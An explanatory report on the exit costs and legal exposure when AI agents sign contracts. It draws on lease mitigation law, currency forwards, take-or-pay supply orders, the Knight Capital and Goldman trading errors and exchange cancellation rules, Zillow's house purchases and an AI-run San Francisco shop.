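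Even consumer rules do not fit agents well. Busch points out in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026) that EU consumer law assumes a human makes the purchasing decision. The law's disclosure rules reflect the limits of human attention, which agents do not share. Consent is a harder problem, because the law requires the consumer to acknowledge explicitly that an order creates an obligation to pay. When an agent places the order, the consumer may never see that notice.

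The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, published in May 2025, proposes a way to adapt. The institute is an independent body that drafts proposals for legal reform, so the rules have no legal force unless legislators adopt them or parties write them into contracts. The rules cover only contracts between consumers and businesses.

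*ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), the institute's account of a launch event, describes two provisions that bear on mistaken purchases. Article 6 requires the supplier of a digital assistant to keep the consumer in control. The supplier might require the consumer to confirm a contract before the assistant makes it, give the consumer a chance to object, or let the consumer opt out entirely. Article 22 limits the attribution of the assistant's actions to the consumer when those actions depart from what the consumer could reasonably expect. The Model Law's attribution rule has no such exception.

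Article 22 moves some of the risk of a faulty assistant onto traders, who had no part in choosing it. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised this concern at the event and suggested that some liability rules might burden suppliers enough to discourage innovation. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission also thought some provisions might be too rigid, though he praised the institute's contribution to legal certainty.

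The retailer cannot use article 22 because it is a business, but delaying its own agent's actions for a set period would give its managers a similar chance to object.

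## Working out how long a contract binds and what leaving costs

If its three contracts are valid, the retailer needs to know how long each one binds it and what leaving would cost. On the assumptions below, leaving all three would cost $190,000, compared with their total face value of $1,628,000. The cost of leaving the lease is the hardest to estimate. It could be $78,000 or $288,000, depending on the rental market and on whether local law makes the landlord look for a new tenant.

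### Finding the first exit date

To work out how long a contract binds, an operator has to check the deadline for giving notice as well as the exit date. Suppose the retailer's lease had a break clause allowing the retailer to leave after 12 months on six months' notice. The retailer would have to give notice by the end of month 6, so discovering the fault in month 7 would be too late. Break clauses often have conditions too, such as having no unpaid rent, and a tenant that doesn't meet them can lose the right to leave.

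Automatic renewal can bind a buyer for longer than the contract's initial term. If a 12-month supply order renews for another year unless the buyer gives 90 days' notice, a buyer that misses the deadline, at about the end of month 9, is committed for 24 months in total.

A contract can bind for a long time without being expensive to leave. The forward binds the retailer for 12 months, but the retailer can neutralise it in minutes with an opposite trade, which nobody can do with a lease.

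### Leases and the search for a new tenant

Suppose the retailer's premises stand empty for six months, and a new tenant then pays $7,000 a month for the remaining 30. The retailer loses the full rent for six months and $1,000 a month after that:

(6 × $8,000) + (30 × $1,000) = $78,000

If nobody takes the premises, the retailer loses all 36 months' rent, or $288,000. Neither figure includes brokers' fees, legal costs or interest.

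Under most contracts, a party harmed by a breach cannot recover losses that it could reasonably have avoided. Lawyers call this the duty to *mitigate*. Whether a landlord has this duty after a business tenant walks out depends on where the premises are.

Texas law is the most helpful to the retailer. Under the Texas Property Code's *Landlord's Duty to Mitigate Damages* (2025), a landlord must mitigate damages if a tenant abandons the premises, and a lease term that waives this duty is void. The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2001) confirms that the rule covers commercial as well as residential landlords. But the retailer can't simply install a replacement tenant, because the Code also forbids subletting without the landlord's consent.

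In New York, a commercial landlord doesn't have to look for a new tenant when one leaves early. Kenneth Cole Productions left a Manhattan office building in December 1991, three years before its lease ended, and later complained that the landlord had deliberately failed to show the space to possible replacements. In *Holy Properties Ltd. v. Kenneth Cole Productions, Inc.* (1995), the New York Court of Appeals held that this was no defence. A landlord can do nothing and collect the full rent, take the premises back and release the tenant, or re-let them on the tenant's behalf. The lease also kept the tenant liable after eviction, and the court upheld an award of $718,841.51.

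A lease can make the money due sooner. New York courts have enforced a clause that made a defaulting tenant owe damages equal to the rent for every month left in the term and did not require the landlord to re-let. In *New 24 W. 40th St. LLC v XE Capital Mgt., LLC*, an appeal court rejected a tenant's argument that such a clause must require the landlord to find a new tenant. With that clause in its lease, the retailer could owe $288,000 as soon as it defaulted.

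California has two systems, and the lease determines which applies. By default, under the California Civil Code's *Section 1951.2* (2023), the lease ends when a tenant breaches it and abandons the premises. The law firm Schorr Law explains that the landlord can then claim the remaining rent, minus any loss the tenant proves the landlord could reasonably have avoided. To help prove this, the retailer should keep a record of everyone who asks about the space. Courts also discount future rent to its present value, according to a California appeal decision on FindLaw.

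The lease can instead adopt the California Civil Code's *Section 1951.4* (2023). The landlord can then keep the lease in effect and collect rent as it falls due, if the tenant may sublet the premises or assign the lease, subject only to reasonable limits. A tenant that sublets stays liable to the landlord, while one that assigns transfers the lease itself.

English landlords can also leave premises empty and claim the rent from a tenant who has left, as the Court of Appeal established in *Reichman & Anor v Beveridge & Anor* (2006). Two solicitors had closed their practice with nearly two years left on their office lease. They said that the landlords had not marketed the premises and had turned away a possible tenant. The court held that this would be no defence even if true, because rent is a debt and the duty to mitigate applies only to damages.

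The court recognised an exception where insisting on the contract would be "wholly unreasonable" and damages would be an adequate remedy. But it thought that an English landlord who takes the premises back probably cannot claim damages for future rent. If the retailer's landlord re-let at $7,000, it would lose the $1,000 difference, so it would have a good reason to keep the lease in force. If the market rent rose above $8,000, the landlord would probably want the premises back.

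An English tenant should therefore look for a replacement itself. Most leases allow one with the landlord's consent, and the court indicated that a landlord who unreasonably refused a suitable candidate would be in a weaker position. The retailer might still cut its exit cost to $78,000, but it would have to find the subtenant and bear the risk that the subtenant stops paying.

Canadian landlords outside Québec have had a similar right since 1971. Lorefice (2026), in *Is it time to exit the highway?*, reports that Aphria left a ten-year office lease in Toronto after a merger and referred possible tenants to its landlord, which declined to meet them. The Supreme Court of Canada heard Aphria's appeal, *Aphria Inc. v. Canada Life Assurance Company, et al*, on February 18, 2026 and reserved its decision. A ruling for Aphria could change the landlords' right and affect leases that companies have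 already signed.

Supporters of a duty to mitigate argue that it reduces waste and that landlords should not be exempt from a rule that applies to almost everyone else. An Australian judge asked why a tomato seller must look for another buyer when a landlord can do nothing. Landlords reply that the tenant keeps the right to occupy the premises, so they are collecting a debt and have no loss to reduce. They add that the tenant may be better placed to find a replacement. The New York judges kept the old rule for a more practical reason: businesses had relied on it.

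The tomato argument is persuasive when a tenant has found a willing replacement and the landlord won't meet them, as in Aphria's case. But even if Aphria won, the retailer might not get the lower figure. Lorefice points out that a landlord who tries and fails to re-let could still claim the full rent.

| Location | Does the landlord have to mitigate? | Exit cost to plan for |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, Québec | Yes | $78,000 if the market is as assumed |
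| California | By default, but the lease can provide otherwise | Depends on the lease and the market |
| New York | No | $288,000 unless the retailer can arrange a replacement |
| England | No | $288,000 unless the retailer can arrange a replacement |
| Rest of Canada | No, but the Supreme Court may change this | $288,000 unless the retailer can arrange a replacement |

Aphria's lease also capped the tenant's liability at two years' rent. BLG (2026) reports that the motion judge read the cap as applying only if the landlord terminated the lease, which this landlord had not done. An operator that relies on a cap should check that it covers rent under a continuing lease as well as damages after termination.

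### Closing a currency forward

The retailer can leave the forward by making an opposite trade. It agrees now to sell €1,000,000 on the date the original forward falls due. If the market rate for that date is $1.06 per euro, the retailer will pay $1,100,000 for the euros and receive $1,060,000 for them, a loss of $40,000. The retailer must use the rate for delivery on that date, which usually differs from today's exchange rate because dollar and euro interest rates differ.

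The original forward stays in force, so the retailer now has two contracts. If it made them with different banks and one bank fails, the retailer still has to perform its contract with the other. Using the same bank for both usually reduces this risk because the two trades can offset each other.

The retailer could also offer to pay the bank to end the forward early. At an interest rate of 4%, a loss of $40,000 in a year is worth about $38,500 today, so the bank should ask for roughly that much plus a charge. The bank doesn't have to agree. Many such trades use the International Swaps and Derivatives Association's standard contract, which allows early termination after a default and certain other events. A party that wants the right to leave at any time has to negotiate it separately.

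If the retailer refuses to perform, the bank can calculate the cost of replacing the trade and claim it from the retailer. The claim should again be near $40,000, before interest and legal costs. But a default on one trade can let the bank close the retailer's other trades too, so the offsetting trade is usually safer.

### Supply contracts

For an ordinary order of goods, the supplier's main claim is for damages. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every American state has adopted for sales, lets a supplier resell goods that a buyer wrongly refuses and claim the shortfall. It can add incidental costs but must subtract any expenses it saved. If the supplier gets $14 a unit for goods that the retailer had agreed to buy at $20, the shortfall over the year is:

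12,000 × ($20 − $14) = $72,000

The claim can be larger if the supplier could have served both the retailer and the replacement buyer, because it has then lost a sale and can claim the lost profit. If each unit costs $11 to make, the lost profit is $9 a unit, or $108,000 in total. A supplier can also claim the full price of finished goods that it cannot resell with reasonable effort, such as packaging printed with the retailer's name.

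The retailer's order is harder to get out of because it is take-or-pay, meaning the retailer must pay even if it doesn't take the goods. American courts have generally treated taking the goods and paying without taking them as two ways of performing such a contract. A buyer that only pays is therefore not in breach, and the supplier has no damages to mitigate. In *M&J Polymers v Imerys Minerals* (2008), an English court held that the rule against contractual penalties could apply to a take-or-pay clause, but it enforced the clause in that case.

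So the retailer should take the goods and resell them itself. The exit cost is still $72,000 if it can sell 1,000 units a month for $14 each after storage and delivery costs. If it can't sell any, it loses the full $240,000. If the corrected forecast calls for 600 units a month, only 400 are surplus, and reselling those at $14 reduces the loss to $28,800.

Contracts for services can also leave a buyer paying for something it tried to cancel. In *White and Carter v McGregor*, a Scottish case from the early 1960s, an employee without specific authority ordered three years of advertising on litter bins. McGregor, the employer, tried to cancel the same day, before the advertising company had done any work. The company carried out the contract anyway and sued for the price. The House of Lords held by a majority that the company could recover it, as the Court of Appeal recounts in *Reichman*.

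McGregor discovered the contract in less than a day and still owed the full price. One of the judges suggested an exception for a party with no legitimate interest in performing, but McGregor had not tried to prove that, and courts have rarely applied the exception since. The company also didn't need McGregor's cooperation to put up the advertisements. A supplier that needs its customer to accept deliveries is usually in a weaker position, unless the contract has a take-or-pay clause.

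Leaving all three contracts would cost $190,000, just under 12% of their face value. The forward accounts for about two-thirds of the face value but only a fifth of the exit cost. On these assumptions it is the cheapest to leave, although an operator that ranked the contracts by size would worry about it most.

### How exit cost changes over time

A lease is normally most expensive to leave right after signing, because all the rent is still to come. The table shows what the retailer would lose by leaving later, assuming that finding a tenant at $7,000 still takes six months.

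| Months since signature | Rent still to come | Exit cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $288,000 | $78,000 |
| 12 | $192,000 | $66,000 |
| 24 | $96,000 | $54,000 |
| 30 | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| 33 | $24,000 | $24,000 |

The exit cost falls by only $1,000 a month for the first 30 months because most of it comes from the six empty months, which the retailer faces whenever it leaves. The cost can even rise if the rental market weakens. If the rent available fell to $5,000 during the first year, leaving at month 12 would cost $102,000.

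On the day the retailer signs the forward at the market rate, it could reverse the trade for little more than the bank's charge. After that, the exit cost changes with the exchange rate, and exiting can bring a gain if the euro rises. An operator that measured exit cost only at signing would treat a forward as almost free to exit, whether it was for €1,000,000 or €100,000,000.

The operator should therefore run a stress test, which estimates what leaving would cost after a bad move in the market. If the forward rate falls 10%, from $1.10 to $0.99, the exit cost is $110,000. In 2022, the euro fell by more than that, from about $1.14 in February to about $0.96 in September, and a fall of the same proportion would cost the retailer about $174,000. If the contract requires collateral, the retailer may also have to provide cash long before the forward falls due.

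The cost of leaving the supply order falls by $6,000 a month if the resale price holds. The order needs a stress test too, because the retailer is exposed to changes in the resale price until it has sold the last delivery.

| Contract | Exit cost on the first assumptions | Exit cost under stress |
|---|---|---|
| Lease | $78,000 | $288,000 if nobody takes the premises |
| Currency forward | $40,000 | $110,000 if the rate is $0.99 |
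| Supply order | $72,000 | $240,000 if nobody buys the goods |
| Total | $190,000 | $638,000 |

The second total applies if everything goes wrong at once. That is pessimistic, but a recession could easily hurt the rental market and the resale price together.

### An agent that keeps signing

So far the retailer has had only three contracts to leave. An agent that orders stock every day can build up a similar exposure from contracts that look harmless one by one. A rough estimate is:

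exposure = contracts per day × detection lag × average exit cost

If an agent places five orders a day and each costs $3,000 to exit, it will have placed 100 orders by the time its operator discovers a fault on day 20. Exiting all of them would cost 5 × 20 × $3,000 = $300,000, which is more than the retailer's three large contracts cost under the first assumptions.

Each extra day the fault goes undetected adds $15,000, which helps the operator judge how much monitoring is worth. A right to cancel each order within two days would help much less than finding the fault sooner, because it would free the operator from only the last ten orders, saving $30,000. An operator can also set an exit-cost budget by working backwards from the loss it could bear.

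The operator has to guess the detection lag in the formula, since nobody knows how long a fault will stay hidden. The fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine went unnoticed for a week. The operator should also add any time between discovering a fault and stopping the agent, because the agent may still be signing contracts.

A fault can also change the other two numbers. An agent that overstates demand will probably order more often and in larger amounts than usual. If both the number of orders and the average exit cost double, the exposure quadruples to $1,200,000, so an estimate based on averages from normal weeks can be far too low.

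The formula also leaves out correlated errors, meaning mistakes that share a cause. If 100 human buyers each made their own forecast, some would order too much and others too little, and the company could move stock between them. An agent with one bad forecast makes the same mistake 100 times, and the retailer then has to resell 100 lots of similar goods at once, which may push the price down. If that raised the average exit cost to $4,500, the exposure would be $450,000. It could be higher if competitors using the same model were selling the same surplus.

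The formula includes only the operator's losses. If the agent buys up scarce stock, another shop may be unable to get any. A supplier may also hire workers for orders that soon stop. These people may have no legal claim against the operator, and if they don't, its exit cost won't include their losses.

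## What trading errors show about stopping and reversing

Stock exchanges dealt with runaway software long before AI agents signed leases. Unlike the retailer's landlord, they have a standing procedure for cancelling mistaken contracts, and an official can often decide within the hour. Knight Capital in 2012 and Goldman Sachs in 2013 both sent American exchanges large numbers of unintended orders. The exchanges cancelled or repriced many of Goldman's trades but very few of Knight's, and Knight lost about twelve times as much.

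### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital traded shares for customers of retail brokers such as E-Trade. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, investigated the firm's trading failure. Its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers and missed the last one. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that the function used to detect when an order was complete, and it never retested the function. The new code reused the switch that turned on the old function.

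When the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on August 1, orders reaching the eighth server turned on the old function. Without its counter, it kept filling orders that were already complete. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders became over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want. It also had a *short* position of about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back.

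Knight could have caught the fault before trading began. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails about an error in the order program, and each one named the old function. Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

The unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit. At the morning's average pace, Knight would have passed that limit in about a second. But Knight had never linked the account to any control that could block orders, so the program kept trading. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, which did not display the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones had come from.

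The staff tried to repair the program while it was still trading, and made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Orders reaching those servers then triggered the old function too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. An operator with a misbehaving agent should first cut off its access to signature and payment services, then look for the cause.

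### Why nearly all of Knight's trades stood

The New York Stock Exchange examined trades in about 140 stocks and cancelled some trades in only six of them, according to *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital* (Rexrode, 2012). In those six, it cancelled only trades at least 30% above or below the day's opening price, under an exchange notice quoted in NHPR's *Sharp Swings In Stocks Renew Concerns About Computer Trading*. One of the six was Wizzard Software, which rose above $14 after closing at $3.50 the night before. Abercrombie & Fitch rose 9% and Harley-Davidson fell 12%, both well short of the 30% threshold.

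The exchange had proposed the 30% threshold in the Federal Register (2010) for errors affecting 20 or more stocks at once. The proposal was part of the response to the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes and traders could not predict which trades exchanges would cancel. The exchange operator Cboe (2022) explained that the new rules left exchanges much less discretion to depart from fixed thresholds.

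Although nobody doubted that Knight had made a mistake, the SEC refused its request for an exemption that would have let it get out of more of the trades. Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, said he would have liked "more flexibility", the Lincoln Daily News (2012) reported. The SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, saw no good reason to "socialize the losses" from one firm's technology, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*.

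Knight therefore had to close its positions by trading. *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012) reports that Knight's buying had pushed up the price of many stocks, and that it appears to have lost the money by selling them back for less. The final loss was over $460 million, or about 7% of the combined value of the positions, and it threatened the firm's survival. Knight's shares fell from $10.33 to $2.58 in two days, and the investors who rescued it paid about $1.50 a share.

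An offsetting trade is usually a cheap way to get out of a financial contract, as it was for the retailer's currency forward. It becomes expensive when the operator's own orders have moved the market. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%.

### Goldman Sachs and the one-dollar options

An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a set price. On August 19, 2013, Goldman switched to a new options system without telling the unit that monitored its options trading, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015). The next morning, a configuration error sent out orders that Goldman had meant to keep in-house until a matching customer order arrived, and priced them all at $1. The SEC (2015) counted about 16,000 such orders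 in less than an hour, before regular trading began.

Unlike Knight, Goldman had circuit breakers that automatically blocked outgoing orders when options messages exceeded a certain rate. But an employee lifted several of the blocks because he believed he had the authority and because nobody objected, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015).

According to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney, Goldman stopped creating orders before the market opened and began cancelling those it had sent, but it did not finish in time. Staff were still lifting the circuit breakers two minutes after the opening, and within minutes other traders had accepted orders for about 1.5 million contracts, covering 150 million shares.

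Goldman lost $38 million, but the SEC said it could have lost $500 million if exchanges had not later cancelled or repriced many of the trades. The $462 million difference is almost exactly what Knight lost. LaCapra and Frankel's *Goldman losses from options glitch in tens of millions* cites an unnamed source as saying that the New York Stock Exchange's parent company cancelled roughly 80% of the erroneous contracts on its two options markets. Another exchange, ISE, repriced most of the trades it reviewed.

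### Was it the price that saved Goldman?

| | Knight Capital | Goldman Sachs |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Shares | Options |
| Price of the mistaken trades | Market prices, which Knight's own orders moved | Orders priced at $1, whatever the option was worth |
| When the mistaken orders went out | For 45 minutes after the opening | For less than an hour before the opening |
| Trades reversed | Trades at least 30% from the opening price, in six stocks | Many, including about 80% of contracts on two markets |
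| Loss | Over $460 million | $38 million |

The prices of Goldman's trades may explain why the exchanges helped Goldman and not Knight. Goldman was selling options for about a dollar when the market price was higher, the economist Richard Sylla told Marketplace (2013). Options exchanges typically cancelled trades at wildly wrong prices, but their decisions became less predictable as the price approached current quotes, according to Carrier Management (2013). This explanation is simpler than the one the brokerage Themis Trading suggested in its blog post *Ripple! Goldman Algo vs. Knight Algo* (2013), that the exchanges were protecting options because options earned them more money. Themis had no direct evidence for this.

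However, the two cases differ in ways that limit the comparison. Shares and options had different rules, and each options exchange had its own procedures, which may have given its officials more room for judgement. Goldman also stopped producing orders before the market opened, while Knight's program traded for 45 minutes. The $500 million figure is an estimate of losses that did not occur.

A single fault at Knight produced trades in both Wizzard and Harley-Davidson on the same morning, and the exchange cancelled only those far enough from the opening price. A rule based on price would not help the retailer either, because its agent agreed to ordinary prices.

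### How exchanges cancel trades now

For most of the trading day, American stock exchanges now try to prevent badly priced trades so that they rarely have to cancel them. The Limit Up-Limit Down scheme sets a price band for each stock. In one of Cboe's examples, a stock trading at $20 can trade only between $18 and $22. If a large order pushes the price to the edge of the band and holds it there, trading pauses for five minutes.

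Since 2022, exchanges have let nearly all trades inside the price bands stand. The Texas Stock Exchange's notice *Clearly Erroneous Execution Rules* (2026) describes reviews as "largely eliminated" during regular hours while the bands are in effect. Cboe argued for the change, saying that traders want certainty and that preventing a bad trade is better than undoing it. The bands would have stopped Wizzard from quadrupling within minutes, but they limit prices, not quantities. A program like Knight's could still buy millions of shares inside them, and its owner would have to keep the shares or sell them at a loss.

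Exchanges still review trades outside regular hours, trades in securities that have no price bands, and trades outside the bands that an exchange's own fault let through. They can also step in when the price at the centre of the band is wrong. Cboe gives the example of a company that merges every ten of its shares into one, so its $5 stock should trade at $50. If the stock mistakenly opens at $5, the exchange's software will correctly calculate a band of $4.50 to $5.50 around the wrong price. An operator makes a similar mistake if it checks its agent's orders against the agent's own faulty forecast.

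Where review is available, exchanges follow what they call *clearly erroneous* rules. The *Clearly Erroneous Rule* of IEX, another American stock exchange, is typical. It covers obvious errors in any term of a trade, including the number of shares, but IEX judges a trade by how far its price was from a reference price, usually the price of the last sale before it.

| Trades under review | Threshold in regular hours, where review is available | Threshold outside regular hours |
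|---|---|---|
| One stock, up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| One stock, over $25 and up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| One stock, over $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 stocks within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more stocks within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

An error that affects more stocks is harder to reverse. Outside regular hours, a trade in a $40 stock can qualify for reversal at 10% from the reference price if the error affects only that stock, but it has to be 30% away if the same fault affects 20 stocks. For errors in fewer than five stocks, the official can also consider other factors, such as a system malfunction. The exchanges apply the stricter test to large events because these may affect so many trades that the market needs a final answer immediately. This puts firms that rely on one automated system at a disadvantage, since a single fault can spread across everything the system trades.

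A firm must ask for a review within 30 minutes of the trade, though an official may allow up to 60 minutes if the price was off by more than three times the threshold. A firm that took 45 minutes to notice a fault, and then asked at once, would normally be too late for trades made in the first 15 minutes. The retailer took 20 days to discover its fault, much longer than either deadline. An exchange can also act on its own initiative.

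An exchange official makes the decision, generally within 30 minutes of the complaint and always before regular trading starts the next day. Either side then has 30 minutes to appeal to a panel of the exchange's chief regulatory officer, or a stand-in, and representatives of two member firms. A firm that loses its appeal pays $500 but can still go to arbitration. If several exchanges have ruled together on a large event, there may be no appeal to the panel.

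The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' own regulator, decides whether to cancel trades made away from exchanges. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* uses the same thresholds. FINRA generally cancels a trade if an exchange has cancelled others at about the same price and time. If several exchanges had related trades and any of them let its trades stand, FINRA will let the off-exchange trade stand too.

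Nasdaq plans to rely on clearly erroneous rules in its new night session, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026). In August 2026, the SEC also approved temporary overnight price bands in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). The exchanges behind the price-band scheme, which they call the LULD Plan, expected the new overnight hours to begin on December 6, 2026.

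### Who pays for a cancellation

Cancelling a trade can hurt a counterparty who has already acted on it. Suppose a trading firm buys 100 option contracts from a faulty program at $1 a share when the market price is $4, and immediately sells them at $4. Each contract covers 100 shares, so the firm has made $30,000. If the exchange then cancels the purchase, the firm has sold 100 contracts it does not own. If the price has risen to $6 by the time it buys replacements, the firm loses $20,000.

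Mark Turner, a head of sales trading, said in Treasury & Risk's *Nasdaq Cancels Some Trades* (2012) that if trades were cancelled, traders who had already sold what they bought would face a risk they had not foreseen. In a passage that Themis Trading quoted, The Wall Street Journal reported that cancelling most of Goldman's trades would hurt many of the firms on the other side.

Repricing a mistaken trade is gentler on the trading firm than cancelling it. If the exchange changes the purchase price from $1 to $4, the firm loses its windfall but keeps the contracts it needs for the later sale, and it breaks even. In May 2015 the options exchange MIAX adopted a harmonised rule for both remedies (*New Rules Regarding Nullification and Adjustment of Options Transactions Including Obvious Errors*, 2015). Since July 2022, options exchanges have repriced obvious errors instead of cancelling them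 whenever at least one side is a customer (MIAX, 2022).

An operator can likewise ask a counterparty to change a contract instead of cancelling it. A supplier that has already bought raw materials may refuse to cancel an order but agree to change its price or quantity.

### Blocking an order before it leaves

The SEC fined both firms under Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also block orders that exceed price or size limits, singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

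Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under Rule 15c3-5. The SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule, so WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* treated the settlement order as a guide to what the SEC expected. Knight had checks earlier in its systems, but the fault arose after them, in the last program before the exchange. The SEC wanted a control at that point, such as a comparison of incoming and outgoing orders, which would have shown 212 orders turning into millions.

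Knight's position limits for its trading groups had another gap. They did not count orders that Knight had sent but nobody had yet accepted, much as a spending cap would not have counted the retailer's unpaid contracts.

Knight had an earlier, smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The SEC criticised Knight for preventing only an exact repeat of the error.

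Goldman paid $7 million. Its price checks before the market opened were too wide, and the SEC found that limits like those Goldman used in regular hours would have caught thousands of the $1 orders. In a failure unrelated to the incident, Goldman calculated its total use of capital only every 30 minutes and had no automatic cut-off. Knight's program, at its average pace, took on about $4.4 billion of positions in 30 minutes.

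Knight's account limit could not block orders. Goldman had circuit breakers that could, but an employee overrode them. An operator therefore needs limits that take effect automatically and a clear rule about who may lift them.

After Knight's failure, trading firms and exchanges discussed "kill switches" that exchanges would run. Exchange rules filed with the SEC in 2025 let a member firm have the exchange block all of the firm's new orders until the firm lifts the block or the trading day ends. This helps a firm that has lost control of its software, but the firm still has to deal with the trades it has already made.

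## What automated purchases and payments show

No exchange official can cancel a mistaken purchase of a house or a pallet of goods. In October 2021 the American property company Zillow, which had relied on software to forecast prices, had contracts to buy about 8,200 houses. AI agents now also order goods, arrange services and send money for real businesses. But the best-documented agents have had small budgets, and people signed their leases for them.

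### Zillow's unfinished purchases

Zillow Offers bought houses from their owners, renovated them and resold them. Services like this use algorithms to predict a house's current and future value (Kahn, 2021, *Zillow’s house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities*). If the prediction is too high, the company overpays for every house it buys based on it.

In mid-October 2021, Zillow stopped signing new contracts to buy houses and blamed a shortage of workers to renovate them. About two weeks later, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of the company's staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, now said that house prices were far less predictable than the company had expected. According to Kahn, Zillow was trying to sell 9,800 houses and had contracts to buy 8,200 more.

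| Quarter of 2021 | Loss from overpaying | Houses responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Third | About $304 million | Bought in that quarter |
| Fourth (forecast) | $240 million to $265 million | Mainly houses Zillow expected to buy in that quarter |

About 45% of the total was therefore still to come when the third quarter ended, mostly on houses that Zillow did not yet own. If the 8,200 houses accounted for nearly all of the later loss, Zillow expected to lose about $30,000 on each. (Kahn gives a single third-quarter charge of $540 million, close to the sum of the two figures in Zillow's release.) Although Zillow could stop making offers at once, it could not avoid the losses on those that sellers had already accepted.

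Zillow's announcement does not make clear whether it was legally required to complete those purchases or chose to. Any legal duty would depend on each contract and on state law. If a buyer backs out, the seller may be able to claim the shortfall on a resale, as with an order of goods, or may ask a court to order the sale. But some American contracts let the buyer withdraw after a bad inspection, and some limit the seller to keeping the deposit.

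If the contract let the seller keep only a $5,000 deposit, Zillow would lose $5,000 by backing out and about $30,000 by completing the purchase, so completing would mean choosing the larger loss. If the seller could claim the whole shortfall in price, backing out would save Zillow very little.

Zillow had commercial reasons to complete purchases even where it could have withdrawn. Some sellers would have been counting on the money to buy their next home. Estate agents were also the company's main customers, and its Premier Agent service earned $359 million from them in that quarter. Zillow listed damage to its relationships with customers and broker partners among its risks. The forecast loss is therefore good evidence of what 8,200 open contracts cost a company that intends to honour them, but weaker evidence of what a court would have made Zillow pay.

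The pricing models were not solely to blame, because Zillow's executives decided how fast to expand. Quarterly revenue from Zillow Offers rose from $186 million to $1.17 billion in a year, and the company seems to have bought most heavily just as growth in the number of sales was peaking. The day after the announcement, Kahn wrote that it was still unclear why Zillow had decided so badly. An AI agent that picks houses and signs for them without review would remove some of the people who might notice a problem, though the people at Zillow did not prevent the losses.

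Analysts at Bank of America looked for overpayment in a sample of more than 300 houses that Zillow had listed for sale. In Austin, the prices Zillow had paid implied a rise of 27% a year since each house last sold, while prices across the city had risen by an average of 6% a year over five years. The comparison probably overstates how much Zillow overpaid, because houses that last sold shortly before the pandemic boom would show a steep annual rise regardless of the buyer, and earlier owners may have paid for improvements.

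Zillow first listed the houses in the sample for about 5% more than it had paid, then cut the asking prices by about 6%. It would have lost 2% on average at those reduced prices. In Austin it was asking 7% less than it had paid. Zillow expected to lose between 5% and 7% across all the houses it owned or had agreed to buy.

Zillow also lacked the capacity to renovate and resell houses as fast as it bought them, which pushed some sales into the next quarter. It expected the closure to take several quarters. The retailer would have the same problem if it had to resell a year's surplus stock through an already full warehouse.

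### Who signed the lease for Andon Market?

An AI agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6, has managed Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, since April 2026. The shop has a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in total. *World's first AI store manager*, a September 2026 episode from the radio host Kim Komando's site, credits Luna with signing it. If that is correct, the shop is a real example of the retailer's lease.

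Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, who founded the testing company Andon Labs, almost certainly signed the lease on their San Francisco shop themselves before handing the shop to Luna, an AI agent. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports this, and Backlund gave ABC News the same account in Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. The lease was the one contract worth more than Luna's whole budget. After signing it, the founders put $100,000 in a bank account, gave Luna a debit card and told it to make a profit.

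Luna did make or arrange many smaller commitments. It found painters and other contractors, advertised for staff, interviewed candidates and chose three people to hire, at $22 to $24 an hour. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post written in Luna's name, reports that the agent ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards and agreed consignment deals with artists, all without prior human approval. An agent's description of its own independence is poor evidence by itself. But in Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, a local artist, Melissa Ayr, also described negotiating directly with Luna over which of her works the store would display and on what terms.

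*AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, an anonymous summary and a weak source, adds that Luna set up internet service, a security system and rubbish collection. These services often have a minimum term, so they may be harder to undo than a bad stock order.

| Commitment | Who arranged it | What leaving would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year lease | The founders | Finding a new tenant, or paying the landlord |
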